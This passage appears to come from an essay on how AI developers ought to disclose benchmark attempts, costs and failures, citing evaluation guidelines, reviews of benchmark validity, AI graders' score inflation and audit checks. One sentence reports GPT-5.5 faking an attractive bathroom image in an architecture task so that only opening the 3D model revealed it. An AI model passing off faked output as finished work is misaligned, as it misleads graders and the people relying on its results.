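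The draft was still the version in use in July, when NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, built on it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Two of the document's recommendations would help with the form. Evaluators should record how well a benchmark covers "the space of relevant tasks", and they should document any changes they make to a test between runs, the reasons for them, and their effect on the results. But the document is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It doesn't cover how to interpret results or most of the special problems of testing AI agents, so it has little about what a company should disclose when it announces one spectacular success.

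*Measuring What Matters*, a review published in November 2025 by Andrew Bean and colleagues, examined 445 benchmarks for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests for comparing models. The review makes eight recommendations, including defining the ability precisely and using a sample of tasks that represents the whole range. The recommendations are for people who build benchmarks, but the one about sampling applies equally to a company that picks problems for its model.

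Mathematicians have also made demands. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, from June 2026, makes recommendations for government, industry and mathematicians. In the autumn, an advisory group of mathematicians asked AI companies to publish the prompts and costs behind their results. The prompts show how much help people gave, and the costs let outsiders estimate the number of attempts if the company includes the failed ones.

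None of these bodies has the power that the FDA has over drug companies. Those who control something a developer wants are probably best placed to insist on the form. A leaderboard could refuse to list a score without it, a journal could require it with the manuscript, and a government department could ask for it before buying a system. Newspapers could print the number of attempts next to the success, or write that the company declined to give it.

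Another approach is to have someone other than the developer choose the tasks. NIST has begun a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme is starting with models that handle images as well as text.

### Secrecy, labour and careless answers

A company may not want rivals to know which problems it is working on, and some lists, such as a list of unrepaired software flaws, are dangerous to publish. The company can usually still publish the counts. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private so that they don't leak into training data, but its paper describes the original population, the filters and the overall results. OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 mathematics problems. When the tasks must stay secret, a developer could publish the number of successes at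 each level of difficulty and show the full list to an outside reviewer.

Keeping tasks private, however, can leave reviewers without enough information to judge a benchmark. On its *Remote Labor Index* page, Epoch AI gives the benchmark the verdict "Not enough info". Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that of eight benchmarks in one round of reviews, one was verified, three were flawed and four lacked enough information for a verdict.

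How long the reporting takes depends on who or what grades the tasks. When a computer runs and checks them, it can record each failure automatically, and the form takes perhaps an hour. Human grading takes far longer. In the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators judge every project and spend an average of 11.4 minutes on each judgement, which comes to about 137 hours for one model.

Using an AI grader saves human effort but can inflate scores. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it until it matched the human verdicts on older models. It ranked newer models roughly correctly but was much too generous, giving GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% when human graders gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a grader could discover this only by opening the 3D model. A developer who can't afford to have people grade every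 result could have a random sample graded by people and report the sample's size.

The third danger is that companies fill in the form as a formality. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One thought that companies often publish such benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", and those who worked in industry relied on internal evaluations for important decisions. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but companies could clearly treat a reporting form the same way. For example, they could complete a field with "Population: challenging historical documents", which gives the reader no useful information.

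A reader can catch some bad answers quickly. The population entry should be precise enough that a stranger could draw another task from that population. The results should add up to the number of tasks tried, as 6, 14 and 60 add up to 80 in the invented example. The total cost should be about the number of tasks tried multiplied by the cost of one attempt.

These checks can't detect failures that the company left out of every entry. An auditor could look for those in the computing bills. If the company in the example had paid $30,000 for its runs on old documents, and the form accounted for only $9,600, the auditor would ask what the other $20,400 had bought, since that is enough for 170 more runs at $120 each.
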